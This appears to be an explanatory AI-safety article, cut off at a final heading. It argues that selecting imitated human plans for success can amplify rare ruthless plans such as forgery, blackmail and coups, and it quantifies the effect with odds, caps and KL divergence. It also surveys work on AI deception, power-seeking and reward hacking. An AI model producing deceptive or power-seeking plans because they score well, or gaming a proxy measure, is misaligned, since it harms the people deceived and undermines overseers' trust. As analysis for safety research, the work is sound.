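# Selecting imitated human plans for success, and whether it makes rare ruthless plans common

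## Imitation, selection and the argument that connects them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act by copying recorded human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with what somebody did in it, such as a chess position and the move a player made, an email and the reply it got, or half a sentence and the word that came next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to what the person did. The resulting model, called an imitator, outputs what a person would do or write in a given situation. The large language models behind today's chatbots start out as imitators of human text, and their developers then train them further by other methods.

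People usually respond to the same situation in different ways, so an imitator assigns a probability to each possible response, and whoever runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the records show a thousand car dealers answering a customer who asks about past accidents, and thirty of them lie. A perfect imitator of those dealers will produce a lie in about three draws out of a hundred. The demonstration distribution is the range of behaviour in the records together with how often each kind occurs, and a perfect imitator reproduces all of it.

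Suppose a dealership now draws a hundred answers for every customer and uses the one most likely to close the sale. If lying sells cars, customers will hear lies in far more than three cases out of a hundred. A more general argument in AI safety holds that a system that faithfully imitates people and then keeps what succeeds may make deceptive and power-grabbing plans much more common than they are among people, even though nobody built the system to deceive.

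### Why imitation looked like a safe route

Imitating people is attractive because their behavior is familiar. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, proposes a nearly minimal version of the idea: putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they type. A model is trained to predict their keystrokes and frozen once its predictions are good enough. Many copies of it then run much faster than a person thinks. The demonstrators can be "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions", and the hope was that enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI while behaving about as well as the household did.

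Commenters on the post argued that people are not reliably safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so a faithful copy of them isn't either. They also argued that a copy accurate enough to be safe is hard to achieve. It has to get human values and strategic reasoning right, and nobody knows in advance which human quirks it can leave out, whereas a system that merely pursues a goal can get by with a crude model of people. The post's author answered that the imitator only has to predict people in the situations it will meet, which requires much less than modelling them completely.

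*Cognitive Emulation* (2023) made a related hope the main research direction of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. Conjecture wanted "predictably boundable systems" as a step towards AI that shares human values. Its systems would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. They would copy the logic of human thought but not the neurons, and contain as little as possible of what Conjecture calls "Magic", meaning computation that works although nobody understands how. They are supposed to be predictable, staying within the human range of ability and failing in ways already familiar from people. As a test, Conjecture proposed that any scheme involving humans should behave much as before if emulations replaced the humans.

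That goes beyond plain imitation, because a model that matches human output may do so by a process quite unlike human reasoning. Conjecture counts big pretrained models among the black boxes it wants to leave behind. The two approaches share the promise that human-like behaviour brings human-like limits. Conjecture hedged that promise in its footnotes. It claimed that our species has long experience of where human thinking works tolerably well, not that people are inherently aligned, and it conceded that a malicious or negligent user could still do great damage.

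Many readers of the proposal doubted that it was feasible. It named no concrete research path, and the job looked harder than building the dangerous kind of AI, so less careful rivals would finish first. Others disputed the claim that people know how to build safe institutions out of human-level parts, pointing to corporations whose leaders were racing one another to build AI. Someone replied that food companies, at least, do not knowingly and routinely poison their customers, which is an improvement on Victorian times. This exchange bears directly on selection, because the head of a large corporation got the position by outcompeting others.

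One reader also worried that many fast copies of a human-like mind would amount to a clever civilisation with thousands of years to plan, though the reader thought it would probably still hold something close to human values. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, conceded in an interview that he expected it to be straightforward to make an emulation superhuman by changing some variables, and that the safety case would then fail. Selection is arguably the easiest such change, since it can leave the model unchanged.

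### Why developers want more than imitation, and how they get it

A plain imitator draws from the whole range of its demonstrators' behavior, so most of the time it performs as well as an ordinary demonstrator. An imitator trained on amateur chess plays amateur chess, blunders included. It is useful because it is fast and cheap, but a firm trying to win a contract would like the plan its best negotiator would produce on her best day. If the training records include such days, the imitator will occasionally output a plan of that quality, and the remaining problem is to pick it out.

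*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay last revised in February 2026 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), makes the stronger claim that imitation can never carry a system far beyond the data that humans created. It concludes that developers who want machines that found new sciences and industries will sooner or later add a process that searches for whatever works. Commenters objected that people invent things, so a good enough imitator of people would too. The author replied that language models can copy a person today and the same person after a month of study, but cannot copy the learning in between in a way that carries over to a subject nobody has yet invented. This dispute matters less for the argument about ruthless plans than for superintelligence, since the ordinary wish for a better-than-average plan is enough to introduce selection.

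Selection for success is any procedure that keeps the plans that do well on some test or score, called the success measure, or makes those plans more likely. The success measure may differ from what the user wants. For example, a firm might score sales pitches by whether the buyer signs, but a fraudulent pitch that gets a signature could also get the firm sued a year later.

The simplest form of selection is best-of-n. Someone draws n plans from the imitator, scores each one and uses the plan with the highest score, without changing the model.

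Top-fraction selection ranks the plans by score, keeps the best fraction q, such as the best tenth, and chooses among those at random. Jessica Taylor proposed systems of this kind as a milder alternative to always taking the highest-scoring plan, and named them quantilizers. The random choice is a safety measure because it limits how much selection can raise the probability of any plan. If q is one tenth, no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was before selection.

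When an imitator is conditioned on success, the selection happens inside the model. The user asks for a plan of the kind that succeeded, so nobody needs to draw plans and test them. The training records may label how each attempt turned out, or the prompt may simply describe a great success, for instance by introducing the text of the pitch that won the largest contract in a firm's history. The imitator then outputs what people tended to write in cases fitting that description. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. However, RyanCarey (2021) pointed out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that the prompt given to a language model already acts as a selection, with q equal to the chance that a person would have written that prompt. This chance is tiny for most prompts, so the cap on how much likelier a plan can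 become is loose.

Refitting on winners changes the model itself. The developer draws many plans from the imitator, keeps the ones that succeeded and trains the imitator on them as if they were new human demonstrations. The retrained imitator then produces the next batch of plans, and the developer can repeat the cycle for as many rounds as the budget allows. Reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of whatever earned a reward, is similar and also counts as selection for success.

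After best-of-n, the rejected plans still exist, so an inspector can compare them with the chosen ones and notice that the chosen plans involve lying more often. Ten rounds of refitting, by contrast, leave only a model whose normal output has the shifted frequencies.

People disagree about how much present systems depend on imitation. According to the essay on ruthless ASI, language models get nearly all their abilities from it. One commenter on the essay objected that reinforcement learning is a growing part of how models are trained, and that evidence from earlier models may not hold for long.

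### What counts as a ruthless plan

A ruthless plan reaches its goal by deceiving, coercing or taking power over others in ways they would reject if they knew. All other plans are ordinary plans. The definition depends only on the means a plan uses, so a kind person can write a ruthless plan for a good cause, and some ruthless plans are legal in some places.

A bluff in poker deceives an opponent, who would call the bet if they knew about it. But bluffing is an ordinary move, and the players accepted it when they sat down, so the opponent has no complaint that it took place. Any player who found out about marked cards would object. The phrase "reject if they knew" therefore has to refer to the way of acting, not to the particular hand.

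Most hard bargaining passes by the same reasoning. A seller who hides the lowest price she would take, or who gets up to leave when she would rather stay, is doing what buyers expect and do themselves. A threat to publish the buyer's medical records is coercion and does not pass. An invented rival offer is a doubtful case, because some buyers would not mind it and others would walk out if they discovered it. Feigning interest in a worthless item in order to concede it later, a tactic that appeared in a 2017 experiment with imitated negotiators, is also doubtful.

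A seller can deceive buyers about a product defect just by staying silent. Suppose a manufacturer knows that a car's brakes fail in cold weather and sells it without telling buyers. The manufacturer hasn't lied, but the plan is ruthless because no buyer accepted unsafe brakes as a normal part of buying a car, and every buyer would object on learning of them. Failing to mention a scratch under the carpet isn't ruthless, because no buyer would care about it.

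The coup poses the opposite problem for the wording. Soldiers staging a coup hide nothing once they have begun, and the people they take power from know what is happening. "If they knew" must therefore include people who do know and reject it. A coup against a tyrant also counts as ruthless, because it takes power over him by force, even if most of the country welcomes it. That seems right, since the definition describes methods and leaves open whether they are ever justified.

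Borderline cases matter because the argument multiplies how often ruthless plans occur by how much harm they do. If feigned interest and invented offers count as ruthless, ruthless plans are common but most do little damage, whereas if only frauds and coups count, they are rare but terrible. Either definition is legitimate, but it is a mistake to combine the frequency from the first with the harm from the second, and this is easy to do when the argument is stated loosely.

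### The argument in five premises

1. The demonstration distribution contains ruthless plans.
2. Ruthless plans do better than ordinary ones on the success measure, at least among the top scorers.
3. Selection for success raises their share accordingly.
4. The imitator can produce competent versions of them.
5. The resulting share, times the number of uses and the harm of each, is unacceptable.

Premise 1 is almost certainly true of any large collection of human writing or behaviour. It could fail for hand-picked demonstrators on narrow tasks. The household of happy volunteers, for example, might go months without producing a ruthless plan if nobody gave them a problem where ruthlessness would help. The base rate is the share of plans that are ruthless before any selection, and much of the disagreement about the argument is over how small that share is.

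The argument depends mostly on premise 2, whose second half is easy to overlook. Ruthless plans might do worse on average, because most frauds collapse and are punished, and still be common at the very top of the ranking, because the few that succeed do so spectacularly. Which of these facts matters depends on the form of selection. Best-of-n with a large n selects only from the extreme top. When selection conditions on a modest success, such as a signed contract, the relevant number is the success ratio, meaning how many times as likely a ruthless plan is to succeed as an ordinary one.

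The premise also depends on who sets the measure. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks's warning about AI systems evolving under natural selection, compares AI development with the domestication of animals. Breeders are intelligent and look ahead, and they can select for docility, obedience and lack of aggression. The paper therefore doubts that selection favours selfish traits even in a competitive and ruthless market, though it agrees that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Similarly, a success measure that reliably marks down deceitful plans could push the success ratio below one. Selection would then make ruthless plans rarer than they are among people. The comparison supports the optimist only to the extent that the measure can detect deceit, which is difficult when a plan deceives well.

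Premise 3 follows arithmetically from the first two. Premise 4 links the human case to the machine. Successful embezzlement depends on particular ledgers, on timing and on what the auditor is likely to check. If the imitator has only a shallow grasp of these details, its embezzlement plans will fail and the scoring will reject them, so premise 2 will hold for human embezzlers but not for imitated ones. This is a real defence when the imitator is weak, but it becomes less effective as imitation improves.

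The last premise combines a calculation with a judgement about what risk people should accept. *What is malevolence?* makes a similar calculation about human beings. It argues that even if the people in control of transformative AI were only about as malevolent as the general population, there would be a nontrivial risk that one of them would behave malevolently. In this case too, the malevolent share is modest, and the risk matters because the stakes are high.

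Premises 1 to 4 can support a weak conclusion and a much stronger one. The weak one is that ruthless plans make up a larger share of selected plans than of people's own plans. When the procedure keeps whatever succeeds, any success ratio above one is enough for this conclusion, whether it is 1.1 or 50.

The strong conclusion, that most of the selected plans are ruthless, requires a far more demanding version of premise 2. If one plan in a thousand is ruthless and selection keeps every successful plan, ruthless plans become the majority only if they are more than 999 times as likely to succeed as ordinary ones. That is impossible on most tasks. If ordinary plans succeed one time in a hundred, for example, even a ruthless plan that never fails is only a hundred times as likely to succeed, and ruthless plans will make up about 9 per cent of those selected. The strong conclusion therefore depends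 on special conditions, such as a task at which ordinary plans almost never succeed, or selection that runs for many rounds.

The argument can use premise 5 with either conclusion. If a service issues a million plans a year and one in a thousand is ruthless, it issues a thousand ruthless plans a year, and whether that is tolerable depends on what those plans are. Showing that ruthless plans will never be the majority therefore refutes only the strong conclusion, not the argument as a whole.

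### Where the parts came from

No single paper or essay appears to make the whole argument. Its parts come from people who were mostly discussing something else. Critics of proposals to imitate people had already objected that a copy of a person inherits the person's failings. Taylor described a system that draws actions from a reference distribution and picks from the top, and people later pointed out in forum posts that generative models fit this description. Writers on malevolence suggested that a small share of bad actors is enough to matter when the stakes are large.

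The most closely related work is the essay on ruthless ASI, which argues that only two methods let an AI accomplish impressive things in practice. The AI can imitate people, or it can search for actions that bring about a desired result, which the essay calls consequentialism and regards as ruthless by default. In the discussion below the essay, its author describes a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asked to make scientific progress. Something has to decide which new ideas to keep, or errors will accumulate. The author claims that this mechanism must select ideas by their results, and that over the centuries it will dilute whatever the models took from human data until none of it is left.

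One commenter thought the dilution could be avoided, because developers could keep training the model for good character throughout, and its existing values could shape what it learns from new experience, much as people's values do. He thought this had a better than 50% chance of producing "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence.

Both sides of that exchange assume that imitators start out safe because the people they imitate are not ruthless. The five premises start from the few people who are ruthless, whom the essay treats as negligible. They also describe something that could happen on the first day of use, without the imitators first spending centuries in a box.

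### Two arguments that resemble it

In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that imitation might be unsafe even without any selection of plans. Human decisions come from planning, he reasoned, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations and predicts those decisions well has probably learned to plan. Its planning process will probably not match the human one exactly. For example, a person may plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model may learn to plan without that limit. Such a planner could find it useful to gain power for almost any goal. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered and allowed that small errors of imitation might be harmless.

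Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate his argument in four steps. First, accomplishing something optimally is often a simpler idea than accomplishing it as a human would. Second, an imitator will eventually find that "optimal" is the simplest description of some of the human actions in its data. Third, it will then act optimally in similar situations. Fourth, acting optimally typically involves gaining complete control over humanity. Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps because a predictor has to account for its whole dataset, and "human in most situations, optimal in these few" is a more complex description than "human throughout". They add that no person has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from optimal planning.

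Krueger had met a similar objection years earlier, in the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*, and called it a very good argument. He replied that neural networks seem to learn in bursts, so a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the human restrictions on planning, and the period in between would be dangerous. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, discusses the worry more generally. Training can produce a model that is itself an optimiser, and the safety properties of the training objective may not carry over to the model's own objective.

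In all of this, the danger comes from a flaw in the imitation. The selection argument applies even to a flawless imitator, so rebutting Krueger does not answer it. Neither does Cohen and Hutter's own case for safety, which is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating people poorly. Their case is about systems that training makes harder to distinguish from people. A system that outputs only the best of ten thousand draws is easy to distinguish from a person, who gets one attempt.

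The other related argument is that optimisation invents behaviour no person ever showed. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that highly capable AI systems trained like today's best models could learn to deceive because deception earns higher reward, and could seek power to pursue their own goals. The essay on ruthless ASI gives a similar example, in which a system meant to make a person happy arrives at drugging that person by force. In both cases, the deception or drugging comes from the reward, and the human data need not contain anything like it.

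If the demonstrations contained no ruthless plans, and the imitator could not piece one together from them, Premise 1 would be false and the selection argument would fail. Krueger's unlimited planner could still arise, because it needs only ordinary human planning, and a process that searches for reward could still discover deception on its own. In a system that developers have refitted or rewarded over many rounds, more than one of these processes may be at work, and a deceptive plan in its output is not enough to show which one produced it.

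## How much selection multiplies a rare plan

Suppose a firm asks an imitator for plans to win a public contract. One plan in a thousand is ruthless and involves, for example, forging references from earlier clients or blackmailing an official. The firm tests each plan in a simulated tender and keeps the ones that win. Ruthless plans win 50 per cent of the time and ordinary plans 10 per cent. These rates are illustrative, and real ruthless plans may or may not have any such advantage.

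Out of a million plans, 1,000 are ruthless, and 500 of those win. Of the 999,000 ordinary plans, 99,900 win. The firm therefore keeps 100,400 plans, of which 500 are ruthless. Ruthless plans are still rare, but their share has risen fivefold, from 0.1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

### The odds rule

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the answer for any rates. Write p for the base rate, a for the chance that a ruthless plan succeeds and b for the chance that an ordinary plan does. Among the successes,

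share of ruthless plans = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

share of ordinary plans = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the denominator and leaves the odds of a ruthless plan after selection:

odds after = p/(1 − p) × a/b

The first factor is the odds of a ruthless plan before selection, and a/b is the success ratio. Keeping only successes therefore multiplies those odds by the success ratio. In the contract example, odds of 1 to 999 become 5 to 999, or a share of 5 in 1,004.

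The amplification factor is 4.98, slightly less than the success ratio of 5. It equals the success rate of ruthless plans (50 per cent) divided by the success rate of all plans (10.04 per cent). The factor falls further below the success ratio as ruthless plans become more common, because their share cannot exceed 100 per cent, while their odds have no upper limit.

On a contract that is much harder to win, ruthless plans succeed 10 per cent of the time and ordinary plans 0.01 per cent, so the success ratio is 1,000. A million draws contain about 100 winning ruthless plans and about 100 winning ordinary ones, so a single selection raises the ruthless share to about 50 per cent. The share is this high even though ruthless plans succeed only a fifth as often as they did on the easier contract, because ordinary plans now almost never win.

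Something similar happens with mistakes in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studied solutions that an automatic check accepts but a human reader rejects. These were more common on harder benchmarks, especially on problems beyond the model's ability. Although a flawed solution differs from a ruthless plan, the same arithmetic applies to both. When good solutions become scarce, anything else that can pass the check makes up a larger share of what passes.

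### Repeated rounds

If the firm retrains the imitator on the winning plans, the next round starts with the higher share. Each round multiplies the odds by the success ratio, so after k rounds they are p/(1 − p) × (a/b)^k. The table follows the easier contract, assuming success rates stay at 50 and 10 per cent.

| Rounds of refitting | Ruthless share of the model's plans | Success rate of all its plans |
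|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 38% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 40% |

An inspector who read 200 plans after the first round would expect to find one ruthless plan. Four rounds later, the success rate has quadrupled entirely because the share of ruthless plans has grown, though the increase looks like excellent progress. With a smaller success ratio, ruthless plans still become the majority, but more slowly. It takes ten rounds if the ratio is 2 and 73 if it is 1.1.

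These results depend on the ratio staying constant, and it might not, because the 10 per cent figure for ordinary plans is an average. Suppose that a fifth of ordinary plans win half the time and the rest never win. The average is still 10 per cent, and the first round still gives a ruthless share of 0.5 per cent. But that round also removes every ordinary plan that never wins, so the surviving ordinary plans win half the time, as often as the ruthless ones. The ratio drops to 1, and the ruthless share stays at 0.5 per cent however many rounds follow. If instead a tenth of ordinary plans always win and the rest never do, the ratio falls to one half after the first round, and ruthless plans become rarer with each later round.

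In the long run, the best plans of each kind matter more than the averages. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. A user draws several outputs from a model and picks one, favouring those with a higher reward, and the next model trains on the picks. Over many rounds, the model converges on the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce, in their original proportions. Progress in each round depends on how much the rewards still vary, and it stops when only the top outputs are left. For the contract, the final ruthless share therefore equals the ruthless share among the very best plans in the original imitator.

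Compounding also needs some luck or novelty in the test. If the simulated tender always gives the same verdict on the same plan, every plan that survives the first round will survive the second, and the second round changes nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) finds the same limit in GRPO, a widely used training method that helped produce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When the reward is pass or fail, and a penalty holds the model near a fixed reference model, the ideal result of each round multiplies the reference probability of every passing output by one common factor and that of every failing output by another. The ratio between two passing plans therefore stays the same through all the rounds. With the contract numbers, the ruthless share could never rise above 0.5 per cent.

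That result describes the exact optimum for a single prompt, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. If the firm bids for a different contract each round, new officials judge the old plans afresh. A model that has picked up a general habit of forging references brings it to the next tender, and compounding can start again. The figures of 38 and 76 per cent therefore fit a developer who refits on many varied tasks better than one who uses a single task with a fixed answer key.

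Developers can also slow the process by mixing the original human demonstrations into each round's training set. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution. In the contract example with a constant ratio of 5, the ruthless share levels off at just under 38 per cent if half the training set is original demonstrations and the rest is winning plans, and below 0.2 per cent if nine tenths is original demonstrations. While ruthless plans are rare, they multiply from round to round only if the success ratio times the fraction of winning plans in the training set is greater than one. For a ratio of 5, winning plans must therefore make up more than one fifth of the training set.

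### Pass/fail tests and graded scores

Suppose the firm keeps the original imitator and draws more plans for each tender. If the test is pass/fail and the firm picks at random among the plans that pass, the share of chosen plans that are ruthless stays at 0.5 per cent whether the firm draws ten plans or ten thousand. The extra draws only raise the chance that at least one plan passes, from 10 per cent with one draw to 65 per cent with ten.

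Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use the same fact to argue that repeated sampling cannot make a weak model match a strong one. They had language models write short programs, at least 200 per task on one benchmark, and found that some programs that passed the benchmark's own tests failed a much more thorough set. Resampling until a program passes cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computing cannot raise. This is mildly reassuring about ruthless plans, since more sampling cannot raise their share among passing plans either.

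The reassurance applies only within a single task. Suppose half of the firm's tenders are like the easier contract and half like the hard one. With one draw per tender, almost all the winning plans come from the easier tenders, and about 0.6 per cent of all winning plans are ruthless. With a thousand draws per tender, some of the hard tenders also yield winners, half of them ruthless, and the ruthless share of all winning plans rises to about 8 per cent. With unlimited draws it reaches 25 per cent. Stroebl and colleagues observed the corresponding effect in programming, where tasks that take many attempts tend to be harder and more prone to false passes. When they penalised each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

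A graded score changes the picture even for one task, because the firm can now rank the plans and take the top one. Suppose that every ruthless plan outranks every ordinary plan. Best-of-n then returns a ruthless plan whenever at least one of the n draws is ruthless. All n draws are ordinary with probability (1 − p)^n, so

ruthless share = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This is a special case of the exact best-of-n formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If p is 1 in 1,000, the share is 1 per cent with ten draws, 9.5 per cent with a hundred and 63 per cent with a thousand. It passes one half at 693 draws.

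A pass/fail test can easily become a graded one without anyone deciding that it should. If fifty plans win the simulated tender, the firm will probably choose the one with the highest profit margin rather than pick at random. If forged references let a bidder charge more, the ruthless plans among the fifty will rank highest.

### Caps on the amplification factor

The worst case for best-of-n is that ruthless plans always rank first, and even then the damage has a limit. Best-of-n can output a ruthless plan only if at least one of the n draws is ruthless. Each draw is ruthless with probability p, so the chance that at least one is ruthless is at most np. The amplification factor is therefore at most n. This cap doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds for any way of choosing one plan out of n, even if the person choosing is looking for ruthless plans. At a hundred draws, the worst-case factor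 is 95, close to the cap. At a thousand, it is only 632, because many batches contain more than one ruthless plan and only one can be chosen.

The limit of 1/q on top-fraction selection also has a short proof. Keeping only the best fraction q of plans gives the rejected plans probability zero and divides the probability of each kept plan by q, so that the probabilities still sum to one. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the amplification factor for any group of plans is at most 1/q. Carey (2019) proves this as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, including the case where a plan straddles the cut-off. If 1 in 1,000 plans is ruthless before selection, at most 1 per cent of the top tenth can be ruthless, and at most 10 per cent of the top hundredth.

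The same reasoning puts a limit on expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes work by Jessica Taylor, whom the AI safety institute employed. It reports her result that the expected harm from a quantilizer choosing from the top tenth is at most ten times that of the original distribution, and at most a hundred times for one choosing from the top hundredth.

Keeping every plan that passes a test is also top-fraction selection, with q equal to the overall pass rate. On the easier contract about 10 per cent of plans pass, so the cap is about 10 and the actual factor is 5. On the hard contract only one plan in 5,000 passes, so the cap is about 5,000 and the actual factor is 500. A developer can limit amplification by fixing q in advance, at one tenth for example, but if they keep drawing until a plan passes, the cap depends on how difficult the task is.

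### Worse on average, more common at the top

Premise 2 requires only that ruthless plans do better among the top scorers. Suppose the firm's scores for ordinary plans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and spread (standard deviation) 1. Ruthless plans have mean −1 and spread 2, so they score worse on average but vary more. The firm keeps plans that score above some threshold.

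| Threshold | Ordinary plans above it | Ruthless plans above it | Success ratio | Ruthless share of kept plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 0.6 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 196 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.13% | 4,700 | 82% |

A score of 4 is four standard deviations above the mean for ordinary plans. Ruthless plans have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the same score is only two and a half standard deviations above their mean. Normal distributions thin out very fast, so a ruthless plan is about 200 times as likely as an ordinary one to score above 4.

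With a threshold of 0, selection makes ruthless plans rarer than in the imitator. A threshold of 1 leaves their share unchanged, and above that the share rises faster and faster as the threshold increases. A developer who found fewer ruthless plans after mild selection would therefore be wrong to conclude that stronger selection is safer still. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the patterns that can occur when a proxy score guides the choice: true quality can improve steadily, improve and then deteriorate, deteriorate and then improve, or deteriorate from the start. If the user cares only about avoiding ruthless plans, the table shows the second pattern.

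Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found that pattern in practice in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Language models answered school-level maths problems, and a separate model scored the answers. As N grew, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers first raised accuracy and then lowered it, even though the scores kept rising. Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the scoring model among the highest scores, from which best-of-N selects when N is large. The errors weren't deliberate deception, but the mechanism requires only that some outputs the user would not want are over-represented among the highest scores.

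It takes many draws to reach the dangerous part of the table, where scores are above 4. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses best-of-N using a standard bound, which puts the expected best of N ordinary scores at no more than √(2 ln N), so the expected best can't reach 4 with fewer than about 3,000 draws. A plan of either kind scores above 4 only about once in 26,000 draws. With these distributions, best-of-N returns a ruthless plan about 0.4 per cent of the time for a hundred draws, 1.8 per cent for a thousand and 8 per cent for ten thousand. In the worst case, where ruthless plans always come first, the figures for a hundred and a thousand draws are 9.5 and 63 per cent. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether ruthless plans always come first or only have the longer tail.

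Repeatedly selecting the top scorers has a related bias. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* examines a search method that scores a batch of solutions, refocuses on the best few per cent and repeats. If the scores are noisy, the method favours solutions that sometimes score very high, as the ruthless plans in the table do, over those with the best average. The paper's remedy, Proportional CE, in effect optimises the average. A similar rule would work against the ruthless plans here, because their average is lower.

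### KL divergence as a cost

The caps n and 1/q belong to particular procedures. KL divergence measures how far any procedure has moved a system away from its imitator. For each plan x, let Q(x) be the probability that the imitator outputs it and P(x) the probability that the new system does. Then

KL = sum over all plans of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

KL divergence measures how much likelier the new system's plans have become. It is the natural logarithm of the number of times likelier each plan is, averaged over the plans that the new system outputs, and its unit is the nat. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, explain it as the amount of evidence an observer could expect to get, by watching the new system act, that it is not the imitator. Developers often penalise KL during reinforcement learning to keep the system close to the model they started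 with.

Making a rare event certain has a minimum price. Suppose the new system outputs nothing but ruthless plans. Compare it with a filtered imitator, meaning the original imitator with every ordinary plan thrown away. The filtered imitator gives each ruthless plan 1/p times its original probability, so for every ruthless plan

ln(P/Q) = ln(1/p) + ln(P/filtered Q)

The average of the last term is the KL divergence between the new system and the filtered imitator, and a KL divergence is never negative. The total is therefore at least ln(1/p), which is 6.9 nats when p is 1 in 1,000. It equals this minimum when the new system and the filtered imitator are identical.

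Partly increasing the share of ruthless plans takes much less selection than making them certain. Raising the share from p to s requires a KL divergence from the imitator of at least s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)). In the contract example, the minimum is 0.004 nats to go from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, 2.8 to reach 50 per cent and 4.7 to reach 76 per cent. Extreme rarity is also a weak defence, because the divergence needed to make a plan certain grows only logarithmically as the plan gets rarer. A plan that the imitator produces once in a million draws requires 13.8 nats, only twice as many as one it produces once in a thousand.

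Best-of-n can move the system by a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For n = 1,000 this limit is 5.9 nats, and making a one-in-a-thousand plan certain takes 6.9, so best-of-1,000 cannot do it. Researchers commonly treated the formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many draws one takes, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, the amount needed to make an output of probability one half certain. The divergence is also capped under the pass/fail contract. If 10 per cent of plans win and the choice among winners is random, it levels off at 2.3 nats, the amount needed to make a win certain, and the ruthless share levels off with it.

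A limit on KL is meaningful only if it covers the whole plan, because small allowances per word add up. An allowance of 0.01 nats per word comes to 10 nats over a thousand words, which Cohen and colleagues calculate corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. They therefore advise developers to consider the total.

### Assumptions that would break the results

The odds rule follows from Bayes' theorem, so its result can be wrong only if its inputs are wrong. The base rate and both success rates must describe the same task, imitator and test. For example, a base rate measured across ordinary business correspondence may be far too low for a tender in a country where firms usually win contracts by bribery.

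The figures for repeated rounds assume that the rates stay the same even though the model changes each round. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that anyone relying on automatic checks for safety should measure the error rates again whenever the model changes. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Both findings can be true because a stronger model's mistakes may be subtler, and so pass more often, yet be so few that most of what passes is correct. Similarly, a better imitator could make both forgeries and honest bids more convincing, so the success ratio could rise or fall.

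Under pass/fail testing, the share stays flat only if the firm draws each plan afresh and chooses at random among those that pass. The cap of n also fails if the firm revises plans instead of drawing new ones. If it repeatedly asks the imitator to improve the best plan so far, later drafts inherit whatever made the first one score well, and p no longer applies to them.

Both caps apply to a single selection, so two rounds of best-of-10 can make a plan up to 100 times as likely. If a system builds a plan in ten steps and takes each step from the top tenth, the cap for the whole plan is a factor of 10 billion, which offers no protection. MIRI notes that Taylor showed quantilizers do badly in some settings, including repeated decisions. Carey also points out that a real quantilizer sees only a sample of demonstrations and learns to approximate the top fraction, so it can behave worse than the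 theorem allows.

The result in the tail example depends on the shapes of the two distributions. If ruthless plans had a smaller spread as well as a lower mean, stricter thresholds would push their share toward zero. If scores could not go above 2, the success ratio would never get far past 3. Real scores might also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, with extreme values much more common, which also affects KL penalties. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the errors in a score have light tails, a system trained with a loose enough KL penalty can still become arbitrarily useful. When the errors have heavy tails, some systems get arbitrarily high scores despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The scoring models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

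The minimum divergence of ln(1/p) holds for any procedure, but p is the imitator's probability, which may differ from the human one. If people never forge references but the imitator wrongly gives forgery a chance of 1 in 1,000, the minimum divergence from the imitator is still 6.9 nats, although the divergence from the human distribution would be infinite.

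## How common ruthless plans are in human behaviour

The calculations above assumed that one plan in a thousand is ruthless, a number chosen for convenience rather than measured. Surveys and records of real conduct give figures from about three serious lies per person per week to six or seven attempted coups per year worldwide. Premise 1 holds on any of these figures, but p is much harder to determine.

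### Everyday lies

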